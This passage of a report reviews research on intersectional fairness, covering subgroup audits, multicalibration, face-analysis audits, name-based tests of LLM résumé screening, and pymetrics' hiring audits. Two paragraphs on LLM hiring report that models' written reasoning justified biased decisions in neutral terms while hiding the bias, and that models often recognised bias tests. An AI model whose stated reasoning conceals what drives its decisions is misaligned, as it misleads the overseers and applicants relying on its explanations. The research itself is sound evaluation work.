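The auditor in these experiments relied on linear regression, so the violations it found are only lower bounds. Kearns and colleagues checked their auditor on Communities and Crime using two protected attributes, the shares of white and of Black residents. With so few attributes, they could test 400 subgroups by brute force. Before any fairness training, 61% of these subgroups had a violation above 0.02, and the largest was 0.028. After about 1,300 rounds, none exceeded 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes, but a search over 18 has far more subgroups in which it could miss a violation.

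*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* tests a stronger search on five datasets from the 2018 census survey of California. The search uses mixed-integer optimization, which solves problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or a 0 for whether a subgroup's definition includes an attribute. If the solver finishes, it has found the worst subgroup. Using samples of 50,000 people, the researchers first audited the recorded outcomes as if they were a perfect classifier's predictions. Among subgroups defined by a weighted score, their search consistently found notably larger violations than GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues.

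A developer who relies on GerryFair could therefore certify a classifier as fair when a better search would find a violation. Anyone can confirm the violation by counting the decisions in the subgroup, so this result does not depend on trusting the solver.

The form of the subgroup also affects how useful an audit is. On data about commuting times, the worst intersection was white women, whereas the search over weighted scores returned a formula with 18 coefficients, which is much harder for a developer to investigate. White women are also a large group, which the weighted measure favors.

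The researchers then trained classifiers under a limit on the violation. Whenever the solver proposed a classifier, they looked for a subgroup whose violation exceeded the limit and added a constraint for it. One dataset has 56 million possible intersections, but no training run needed more than 47 constraints.

The other intersections were not necessarily all treated well. The limit was 0.01 on four of the datasets, so a group with less than 1% of the population could not exceed it. With 12 protected attributes, each person belongs to 2^12 = 4,096 groups, including the one that contains everybody. At most 409,600 groups can therefore contain 1% of the population or more, which is less than 1% of the 56 million groups. The constraints protected people in the remaining groups only as members of larger groups.

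Within these limits, the repair reduced accuracy modestly, and on some datasets hardly at all. Unlike the early experiments, this one also used held-out data, with 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing. Violations on the test data were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. On the public health insurance dataset, GerryFair was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on its training data. On the fifth dataset, about people who move house, ordinary training already met the limit of 0.01, so the researchers lowered it to 0.005 to create a violation for GerryFair to repair.

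### Models that are already calibrated

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, some defined by one attribute and some by two, such as Black women. They measured calibration error, roughly the average distance between the scores and the true rates, in the group where it was largest.

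They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from scores to observed outcomes for the whole population, without using group membership. The table shows some of their results for predicting medical visits on MEPS, a survey of medical spending. Each cell gives the worst-group calibration error, followed by the overall accuracy.

| Original model | No repair | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Isotonic regression |
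|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086, 86.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.089, 86.4% |
| Random forest | 0.083, 86.3% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.084, 86.2% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186, 85.7% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.218, 84.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287, 71.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.122, 83.1% |

Multicalibration greatly improved the two models with poorly calibrated scores, the support vector machine and naive Bayes. It made the neural network and the random forest less accurate without helping their worst group. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement without using any group information.

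The multicalibration column is the same for every model. The most likely explanation is that the best settings on the validation data gave all the training records to the repair algorithm and left none for the original model. Repairs need data the model wasn't trained on, so a developer has to hold some records back from training. On a dataset of mortgage applications, a neural network had the best worst-group calibration when 40% of the training data went to repairs, but the best accuracy when only 10% did. The fairer split lowered accuracy by about two points. The mortgage dataset was also the only tabular one where multicalibration clearly helped models that are usually well calibrated, lowering their worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07.

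Ordinary training does well on this measure because it rewards accurate scores. If a model underestimates the risk for older women and has the inputs to correct this, the correction lowers its training loss. Kearns and colleagues found violations on a different measure, false positive rates, which can differ between groups even when scores are perfectly calibrated.

The tabular results may also be close to the limit of what these datasets can show. Hansen and colleagues used only groups that made up more than 0.5% of a dataset. MEPS has about 11,000 records, so the smallest such group would have about 55 people, and fewer in the test set. About 17% of the records are positive, so in a group of 55 the observed rate would typically differ from a perfectly accurate score by about five percentage points through chance alone. If the worst group is that small, much of an error of 0.08 could be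 noise that no algorithm can remove. Excluding smaller groups is sensible, but it leaves out the people for whom ordinary training has the least data.

Larger models benefited more. On image and text datasets, the multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced worst-group error in five of six experiments. For one image model trained on medical scans, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model classifying toxic comments, multicalibration reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it further, to 0.032. Multicalibration did better for a model classifying product reviews, reducing the error from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression. It seems sensible to try isotonic regression first, since it is simpler, and then check the error in each group.

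Futami and Ishida found a similar pattern in 2026. They trained six kinds of model on four tabular datasets with ten random seeds each, for 240 runs. Even when the repairs used complete labels, multicalibration did not always help, partly because the original violations were often small. Models trained on incomplete labels started with larger violations and had more room for improvement. Platt scaling, another simple correction applied to the whole population, was again hard to outperform.

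### Groups the repair did not know about

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the practical difficulty to most multicalibration algorithms repeatedly rounding scores to a fixed set of values. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Meta that avoids this rounding. The method trains decision trees on the original features plus the current score, so the trees can find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are off. It repeats this until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The developer supplies features such as age and country but no list of groups.

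Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, with logistic regression as the original model. They measured error in two collections of groups. The first had fewer than 15 groups per dataset, which the older multicalibration methods could use for their repairs. The second was a large set of automatically generated combinations. The table gives the average reduction in the worst group's error.

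| Method | Groups on the short list | Large generated set |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Discretization-free multicalibration | 51% | 12% |
| Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the error by more than a third in the groups it was given, but barely reduced it in the larger set. On four of the 11 datasets, it increased the worst error in the larger set. This is perhaps the clearest benchmark evidence that correcting errors in listed groups can leave errors in unlisted ones, although it concerns calibration rather than acceptance rates.

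MCGrad's improvements ranged from 3% on the smallest dataset to 93% on one with 3.2 million records. These percentages are hard to compare because Tax and colleagues measure the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, and the same gap counts for more in a larger dataset. The improvements also depend on the base model, since logistic regression leaves more for the trees to correct than a stronger model would.

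Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it improved the log loss, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are, in 89% of cases. Meta adopted it partly for its speed. With 1,000 groups, it adds about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. These production figures measure overall performance, so they show that multicalibration can be worthwhile at industrial scale, but not how much any subgroup gained.

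### Levelling down

A fairness method can close a gap by treating the better-off group worse without helping anyone else. Critics call this levelling down. In the earlier example with four groups of applicants, enforcing parity by race and by sex had this effect on white men.

Benchmark results can hide levelling down, in which a method closes the gap between groups by making one worse off without helping the other, because they usually emphasize overall error and the size of the largest gap. Suppose two groups have false positive rates of 30% and 10%. A method could bring both rates to 10%, 20% or 30%, and the gap would be zero each time. At 30%, the second group is worse off and the first has gained nothing. A rise in overall error does not show that this has happened, since the additional errors may be false negatives, which a constraint on false positive rates does not cover. To detect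 levelling down, researchers would have to report each group's error rates before and after applying the method.

The brute-force check on Communities and Crime shows that fairness training can shift the burden of errors from one group to another. At first, the classifier wrongly labeled mostly white communities as high-crime more often than mostly Black ones. By the seventh round this pattern had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had switched back. The swings shrank as training continued, but a developer who stopped after seven rounds would have made mostly Black communities worse off. In one of the MEPS results, nobody clearly benefited, because the neural network was less accurate overall after multicalibration and its worst-group error was slightly higher.

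A repair can also harm a disadvantaged group that the data do not record. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* warns of this "debiasing paradox" and cites 2021 work by Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier on how quotas can reduce the representation of the most under-represented groups. Its example is caregiving, which contributes to the pay gap between men and women.

The same thing could happen with promotions. Suppose an employer promotes 50% of staff without caregiving duties and 20% of those with them, whatever their sex. If 20 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are caregivers, it promotes 44 men and 32 women. To equalize the rates for men and women without changing the total, it has to promote 38 of each, so six men lose their promotions. If it ranks its staff and drops the lowest-ranked men, the four male caregivers it would have promoted may be among those six. The promotion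 rate for male caregivers would then fall from 20% to zero, although it was already no higher than the rate for female caregivers.

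## Tests of face analysis and résumé scoring

In the benchmark experiments, researchers tested models they had trained themselves. Outsiders can also test commercial systems by feeding them photographs, invented résumés or other inputs and comparing the outputs across groups. Because they choose the inputs, they can avoid having too few examples from a subgroup such as Black women.

### Three face classifiers in 2017

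In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used a six-point scale from dermatology to sort the faces into darker and lighter skin types.

Older tests could have revealed little about darker-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. A classifier that got a third of them wrong would have lost about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. In 2015, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tests such software, had studied ethnicity by comparing people's countries of origin, but none of the ten locations it covered was in Africa or the Caribbean.

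The table shows the share of each group that the products misclassified. The last column shows the rate expected for darker-skinned women if the effects of sex and skin type had just been added together.

| | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, if effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 5.9% |
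| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

All three products would also have failed a marginal test, so this was not fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense. Their error rates were 8 to 21 points higher for women than for men, and 12 to 19 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. But the marginal figures were misleading about who was affected. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, and the whole gap came from women, because it did just as well on darker men as on lighter men.

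Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, since the European portraits were generally sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because their quality was more consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker women in that group and none of the other South African subjects. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that skin color may not be the full explanation, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

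### What the vendors repaired

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested them on the same portraits and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The larger drop left an error rate of about 4%. The smaller one left about 17%, so one of the companies still misclassified about one darker woman in six. (That company was IBM or Face++, because Microsoft's overall error had fallen too far.)

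Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. The contrast suggests that publicity prompted the repairs, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether their products had been improving too.

A company could have passed the retest by tuning its product to portraits of parliamentarians. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides a better check because it uses new photographs and additional tasks. At the time, lawmakers were proposing to make audits like *Gender Shades* a condition for approving the technology, and the paper warns against relying on them for that.

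The test set had 20 celebrities in each of the four groups and 20 photographs of each person. In October 2019 the researchers used it to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that earlier audits had not covered. By then Amazon had also updated its product. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups, in percentage points.

| | Sex | Age, within 8 years | Name of the celebrity | Smiling or not |
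|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 3.0 |

Microsoft and Amazon had clearly done more than memorize the published test. Microsoft's product got the sex wrong in only one of the 1,600 new photographs, and Amazon's in four. Clarifai's still had a gap like those of 2017. The photographs may have been easy, though, because these products also identify celebrities by name, and their developers had probably trained them on some of the same faces.

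On age, both audited companies had accuracy gaps of about 29 points between groups, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because nobody had measured the age task earlier and the companies may have improved it as well. Age is also harder to judge than sex. A product that is 99.9% accurate on sex has almost no room for a gap, whereas Microsoft's was only 74% accurate on age. With 20 celebrities in each group, a 29-point gap is a difference of about six people.

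This evidence suggests that Microsoft and Amazon fixed the audited task for the audited groups. The improvement extended beyond the published test, but not to all face analysis for darker-skinned women. The audits also did not cover everyone at risk. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because facial analysis had locked them out of their accounts. They also question whether companies should even try to perfect software that predicts a person's sex, since it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

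### Names on 361,000 résumés

Tests of hiring software usually vary the applicant's name. The method comes from labor economics, where researchers send employers matching applications under names that suggest different races or sexes.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, then assigned each résumé a name that signaled race and sex. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored every résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers also estimated how score differences between the groups would affect hiring if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

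| Compared with white men | Score | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

A comparison by race alone hides most of the penalty for Black men because Black women's higher scores offset it. Relative to white men, the average is (0.379 − 0.303)/2 = 0.038 for Black applicants and (0.223 + 0)/2 = 0.112 for white applicants. The difference, −0.074, is about a quarter of the penalty for Black men and was not significant at the 5% level. A comparison by sex alone would have shown a larger gap, with women scoring 0.45 points higher than men, but it would have suggested a problem for men in general.

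These effects are small. If the four groups are equal in size, about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women reach the cutoff, a ratio of 91%, so the system would pass the four-fifths rule even if an auditor compared all four groups. Still, a difference of a point or two matters when many employers use the same model. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, estimates that the effect could reach 150,000 Black men in the United States even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs.

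The result held for jobs with high and low shares of Black workers, and when the prompt included a full job advertisement, with or without an equal opportunity statement. The published version added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and all five models gave women higher scores. The evidence on Black men is less uniform, because the abstract by An and colleagues reports bias against them in "many models", not all.

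Other studies from the same period differ on which group fares worst. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models never favored Black male names over white male names, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which models gave advice about named people, and the advice about Black women was the least favorable across 42 prompt templates. An auditor who checked only Black men because of the résumé results would have missed the less favorable advice about Black women.

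### Newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report the largest replication on recent models. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was Black or white, and most also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex.

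GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, called back white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white applicants, and nine favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.9 points in this experiment, although An and colleagues had found that it gave women higher scores. The task may explain the reversal. An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and the model answered yes for 91% of applicants. The direction of a model's bias in one test is a poor guide to its direction in another. In the replication, GPT-oss-120b also called back 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, an unexplained gap that is larger than a change of names should produce.

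Gao and colleagues report race and sex separately, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the penalty for Black men has gone. GPT-5.4-mini's gaps were about 0.1 points by race and by sex, but larger gaps between the four combinations of race and sex could have cancelled out in both comparisons, as in Example 1.1. The researchers collected answers for all four combinations, so they could check for this.

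Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests and planned 36 comparisons, none of which was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The names they used covered every combination of race and sex, but the planned comparisons again treated race and sex separately: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men.

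*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared intersectional groups directly. It used 400 first names, 40 for each of ten combinations of sex with a racial or ethnic group, and compared all 45 pairs of groups. Three of the four models tested showed no significant differences, while the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For one orthopedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names, a far larger gap than any that An and colleagues found.

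The three null results are encouraging, but the test could easily have missed a small effect. If individual names randomly shift a score by a typical 2 points, chance alone will typically separate the averages of two sets of 40 names by about 0.45 points, which is more than the 0.3-point penalty for Black men in the earlier study. Roy and colleagues warn that finding no significant difference does not make a model neutral.

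### Passing the familiar test

A model can pass a simple name test and still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with an existing test in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed very little bias when instructed to avoid it. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning justified the biased decisions in neutral terms and showed no sign of the bias.

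Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the bias by editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found one direction in those numbers that tracks race and another that tracks gender, and set the values along both to a neutral midpoint. Gaps fell to less than 2.5 points, and usually less than 1. But the edit handles race and gender separately, so if a model also represents something specific to Black men that neither direction captures, the edit could leave it in place.

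Models might also behave better because they detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, then asked what the request was for. The models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the answers gave that explanation only 2% of the time. The hidden version also showed no significant gap between Black and white applicants. At least for hiring, this is evidence against the idea that these models were fair only because they detected the test.

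Gaps that appear in some tests but not others may also arise because models are sensitive to small changes of any kind. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that résumé-retrieval models could react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. Auditors therefore also need to test irrelevant changes, to measure how much the output varies when demographics stay the same.

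### What could have caused the penalty for Black men

When a test assigns names at random, a difference in scores is strong evidence that the names affected the scores, but weaker evidence that race did, because names also suggest social class and foreign origin. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different and sometimes opposite conclusions.

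Random assignment also doesn't explain how a model came to respond that way. VoxDev's summary suggests two possible causes: stereotypes in the model's training text, and attempts to remove bias that overcorrected for some groups. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They also suspect post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior. The shift that Gao and colleagues found after 2023 is consistent with this, but newer models also differ in size and training data, and only one model in that comparison dates from 2023.

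If developers had trained GPT-3.5 to equalize scores by race and by sex, that training could have produced the penalty for Black men. The near-zero race gap fits this explanation, but women scored well above men, so the model would have failed a two-sided test for sex. The pattern fits better with one-sided checks that women and Black applicants do not score lower than others. This is speculation, since one cannot tell from the scores what the developers were aiming for.

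Comparing a model before and after post-training would be more informative. Researchers could do this with open models whose developers release both versions, by giving both the same résumés and comparing the results for all four groups. The earlier version may not follow instructions, so they would have to compare how likely it is to continue the text with "yes" or "no". If the earlier version already penalizes Black men as much as the later one does, the likely source is the original training text. If it penalizes Black men and Black women alike, and post-training helps only the women, the race gap has narrowed without benefiting Black men.

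Even that second result would not show that a marginal target was responsible, because post-training changes many things at once. A developer could isolate the target's effect by training three copies of the same model: one with no examples about bias, one with examples that compare races and sexes separately, and one with examples that compare all four combinations of race and sex. If only the copy trained on separate comparisons penalized Black men, the marginal target would be the cause.

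Developers' records of which bias tests they used would help too. Those tests may have covered combinations of attributes as well as single ones. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, has a category that combines race and gender. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used that category to evaluate six recent models.

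## Hiring systems tested against the four-fifths rule

Experiments with invented résumés measure how a model responds to a name, but not what happens to real applicants. Some of the best evidence on them concerns pymetrics, a company whose software recommended or rejected people based on how they played online games. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before an employer could use it, and outside auditors confirmed that its code ran the test correctly. But when researchers later analyzed about 4.2 million applications, roughly one position in ten failed the rule for Black applicants.

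### What the rule measures

The four-fifths rule sets an 80% threshold for the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Under the 1978 federal guidelines, only an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must justify it, usually with a study showing that the procedure is a valid way to select people for the job. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that these studies are complex and expensive, so employers have always had a strong reason to stay above 80%.

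A hiring procedure that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still be unlawful. Courts have generally declined to treat the rule as a legal test, and usually ask whether the gap in selection rates is statistically significant. If it is, the employer has to show that the procedure is job-related and necessary. A plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs.

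The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule, with a ratio of 75%. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with 81%, although its gap is 17 percentage points, compared with half a point for the first employer.

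The same thing happens when an employer moves the cut-off score. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

| Pass rate, higher-scoring group | Pass rate, lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 92% |
| 50% | 42% | 84% |
| 30% | 23% | 78% |
| 10% | 7% | 69% |

An employer that fails the four-fifths rule at a strict cut-off can often pass by choosing a more lenient one, without changing anyone's score. Raghavan and Kim warn that the ranking of candidates may still favor one group, which matters if recruiters later use it to decide whom to interview.

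### How pymetrics searched for a model

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's method. Applicants played twelve games based on psychological experiments, which produced 64 measurements of traits such as attention to risk. For each job, 50 to 100 of the client's best current employees played the same games. The company then trained a model to distinguish these employees from a sample of other players, so the model in effect picked out applicants who played like the client's best staff.

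The company used a separate dataset, the "bias group", only to test fairness. It typically covered more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal proportions from each protected group. The company searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well and produced small gaps between these groups. It never gave the model race or sex as an input.

Clients usually saw applicants in three tiers, divided at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the score. The search used impact ratios at the 70th percentile, and the final model had to pass at both cutoffs. The test covered seven categories: men, women, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial people. If no model passed, the company could ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, and it deployed no model if that also failed.

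No step compared Black women with white men, so a model could pass even if modest gaps by race and by sex combined into a much larger gap for Black women.

### The audit

In 2020 pymetrics paid for an audit by computer scientists at Northeastern University. The payment went to the university as a grant, and the auditors received it before they delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper, though the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

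Wilson and colleagues found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for all seven categories. They also posed as a dishonest client and supplied fabricated data about current employees, but could not get a biased model past the test. The software would have let a pymetrics data scientist upload an untested model, so the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

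The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's categories, and not to evaluate combinations of race and sex. They explain that pymetrics was interested in these combinations but saw a legal risk. A company can defend choosing a less accurate model to meet a federal standard, but it might be sued for giving up accuracy to meet a standard that regulators do not recognize. That risk may justify not optimizing for intersectional groups, but it is a weaker reason to avoid measuring outcomes for them.

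The auditors also could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. The group contained only people who had applied to the company's earlier clients and answered an optional survey. The company said it also rechecked deployed models against real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it.

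### Four million applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with the company let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings.

The researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection. Each position received about 2,400 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at anyone the software had not recommended. They first calculated selection rates across all positions together, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 80% and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions.

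| | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 91% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 90% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 97% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 100% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

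The last column shows how many more applications the software would have recommended if the group's selection rate had matched that of the most selected group in those positions. The analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race, so the denominators are well below 1,746. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

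Every group easily passes the four-fifths rule when the positions are combined, but 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reported only combined figures.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions and lost 11,513 recommendations, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants the average gap was 25 points. Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, the loss is about 7.5 points. A selection rate 7.5 points below the white rate of 58.3% would still be 87% of it, so a severe problem in a quarter of the applications can leave the combined figure well above 80%.

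The combined figures therefore fit the definition of fairness gerrymandering, with the job as one of the attributes. Selection rates meet the rule for Black applicants as a whole but not for Black applicants to particular positions. Unlike in Example 1.1, where opposite errors cancel exactly, few positions here had adverse impact on white applicants. The gaps disappeared from the combined figures mainly because smaller gaps in other positions diluted them.

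Bommasani and colleagues argue that combining positions misreads the federal guidelines, which apply to each job separately and were meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. Even grouping positions into broad occupations hides most of the disparities. The only average ratios then below 80% are in architecture and engineering, at 65% for Black applicants and 79% for Asian applicants.

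These results do not prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and did not know whether a less discriminatory model was available. They also saw only recommendations and did not see final hiring decisions.

### Why models that passed could fail

Combining positions explains why the published figures looked good, but not why the gaps existed. The company's procedure tested each model separately, so a model with a 29-point gap should have failed before any employer used it.

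Different cut-offs are unlikely to be the main cause. On average, the software recommended 58% of a position's applicants. That is more lenient than either cut-off in the company's test, and a more lenient cut-off usually raises the impact ratio. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, two groups can pass the test at the 70th percentile only if their averages are within about 0.2 standard deviations of each other. A gap of 29 points near the middle of the range implies that the averages differ by about 0.75 standard deviations.

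Chance in the original test cannot explain it either. In a bias group of 10,000 split evenly among five racial groups, random variation typically shifts the measured gap between two of them by less than two percentage points.

Missing data is a more serious concern, since about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. But it could create a typical gap only if applicants disclosed their race very selectively. Suppose 500 Black people apply for a job, the software recommends 60% of them, and only 200 give their race. The recommendation rate among those 200 would be 31% only if rejected applicants were more than three times as likely to give their race as recommended ones. That is hard to believe, especially as applicants took the survey straight after the games. Employers could also stop pymetrics from asking about race, so some of the missing data probably covers entire positions.

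Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the problem, because they exclude people whose race was not recorded and positions with too little data. This is a good argument about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among the positions they could not test.

The most plausible explanation is that real applicants differed from the bias group. A group's selection rate depends on which of its members are in the data, not how many, so having equal numbers from each race was not itself the problem. Suppose a bank's best analysts mostly come from a few universities and tend to play the games in a similar way. Many white applicants to the bank come from those universities, but few Black applicants do. In a general pool of past players, hardly anyone of any race went to them, so the model could pass the four-fifths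 rule there and fail it at the bank. Raghavan and Kim make the same point about location, noting that a model with equal selection rates in New York City may not have them in Atlanta.

Some of the models may also have gone through a different test. One client in the 2020 audit had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test, and Wilson and colleagues said their conclusions did not extend to customized models. The company's later checks on real applicants should have caught some of the failures, but the 2026 results do not separate out the models it then withdrew.

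Someone could separate these explanations by using the models that had adverse impact to score people who had applied for other jobs. This is possible because the models always give the same score to the same gameplay, and pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of them for another part of the study. If the gaps disappeared, the cause would be who applied for the original positions. If they remained, the models would probably have failed a proper test before use. The researchers' access to the data ended in December 2025, so the company would have to run this check or grant access again.

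### Results by race and sex

Bommasani and colleagues also report the combinations that the 2020 audit left out.

| | Selection rate, all positions | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% | 7,838 |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% | 8,610 |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 (6.7%) | 19.6% | 16,602 |
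| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 (5.2%) | 19.5% | 24,434 |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.4%) | 0.7% | 406 |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.9% | 1,144 |

Part of the difference between the figures of 43.8% for Black women and 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole comes from the method. Each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and splitting by sex doubles the number of groups that could be the highest. Suppose a model recommends 62% of white women, 56% of white men and 48% of all Black applicants, and that there are as many white women as white men. The Black rate is 81% of the overall white rate, which passes the four-fifths rule, but 77% of the rate for white women, which fails, even though the model's recommendations are the same in both comparisons.

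Splitting the groups also makes statistical significance harder to reach, which may be why fewer positions have adverse impact on Black women than on Black applicants as a whole. The positions that do have adverse impact on Black women must be larger on average, since they account for a much greater share of applications.

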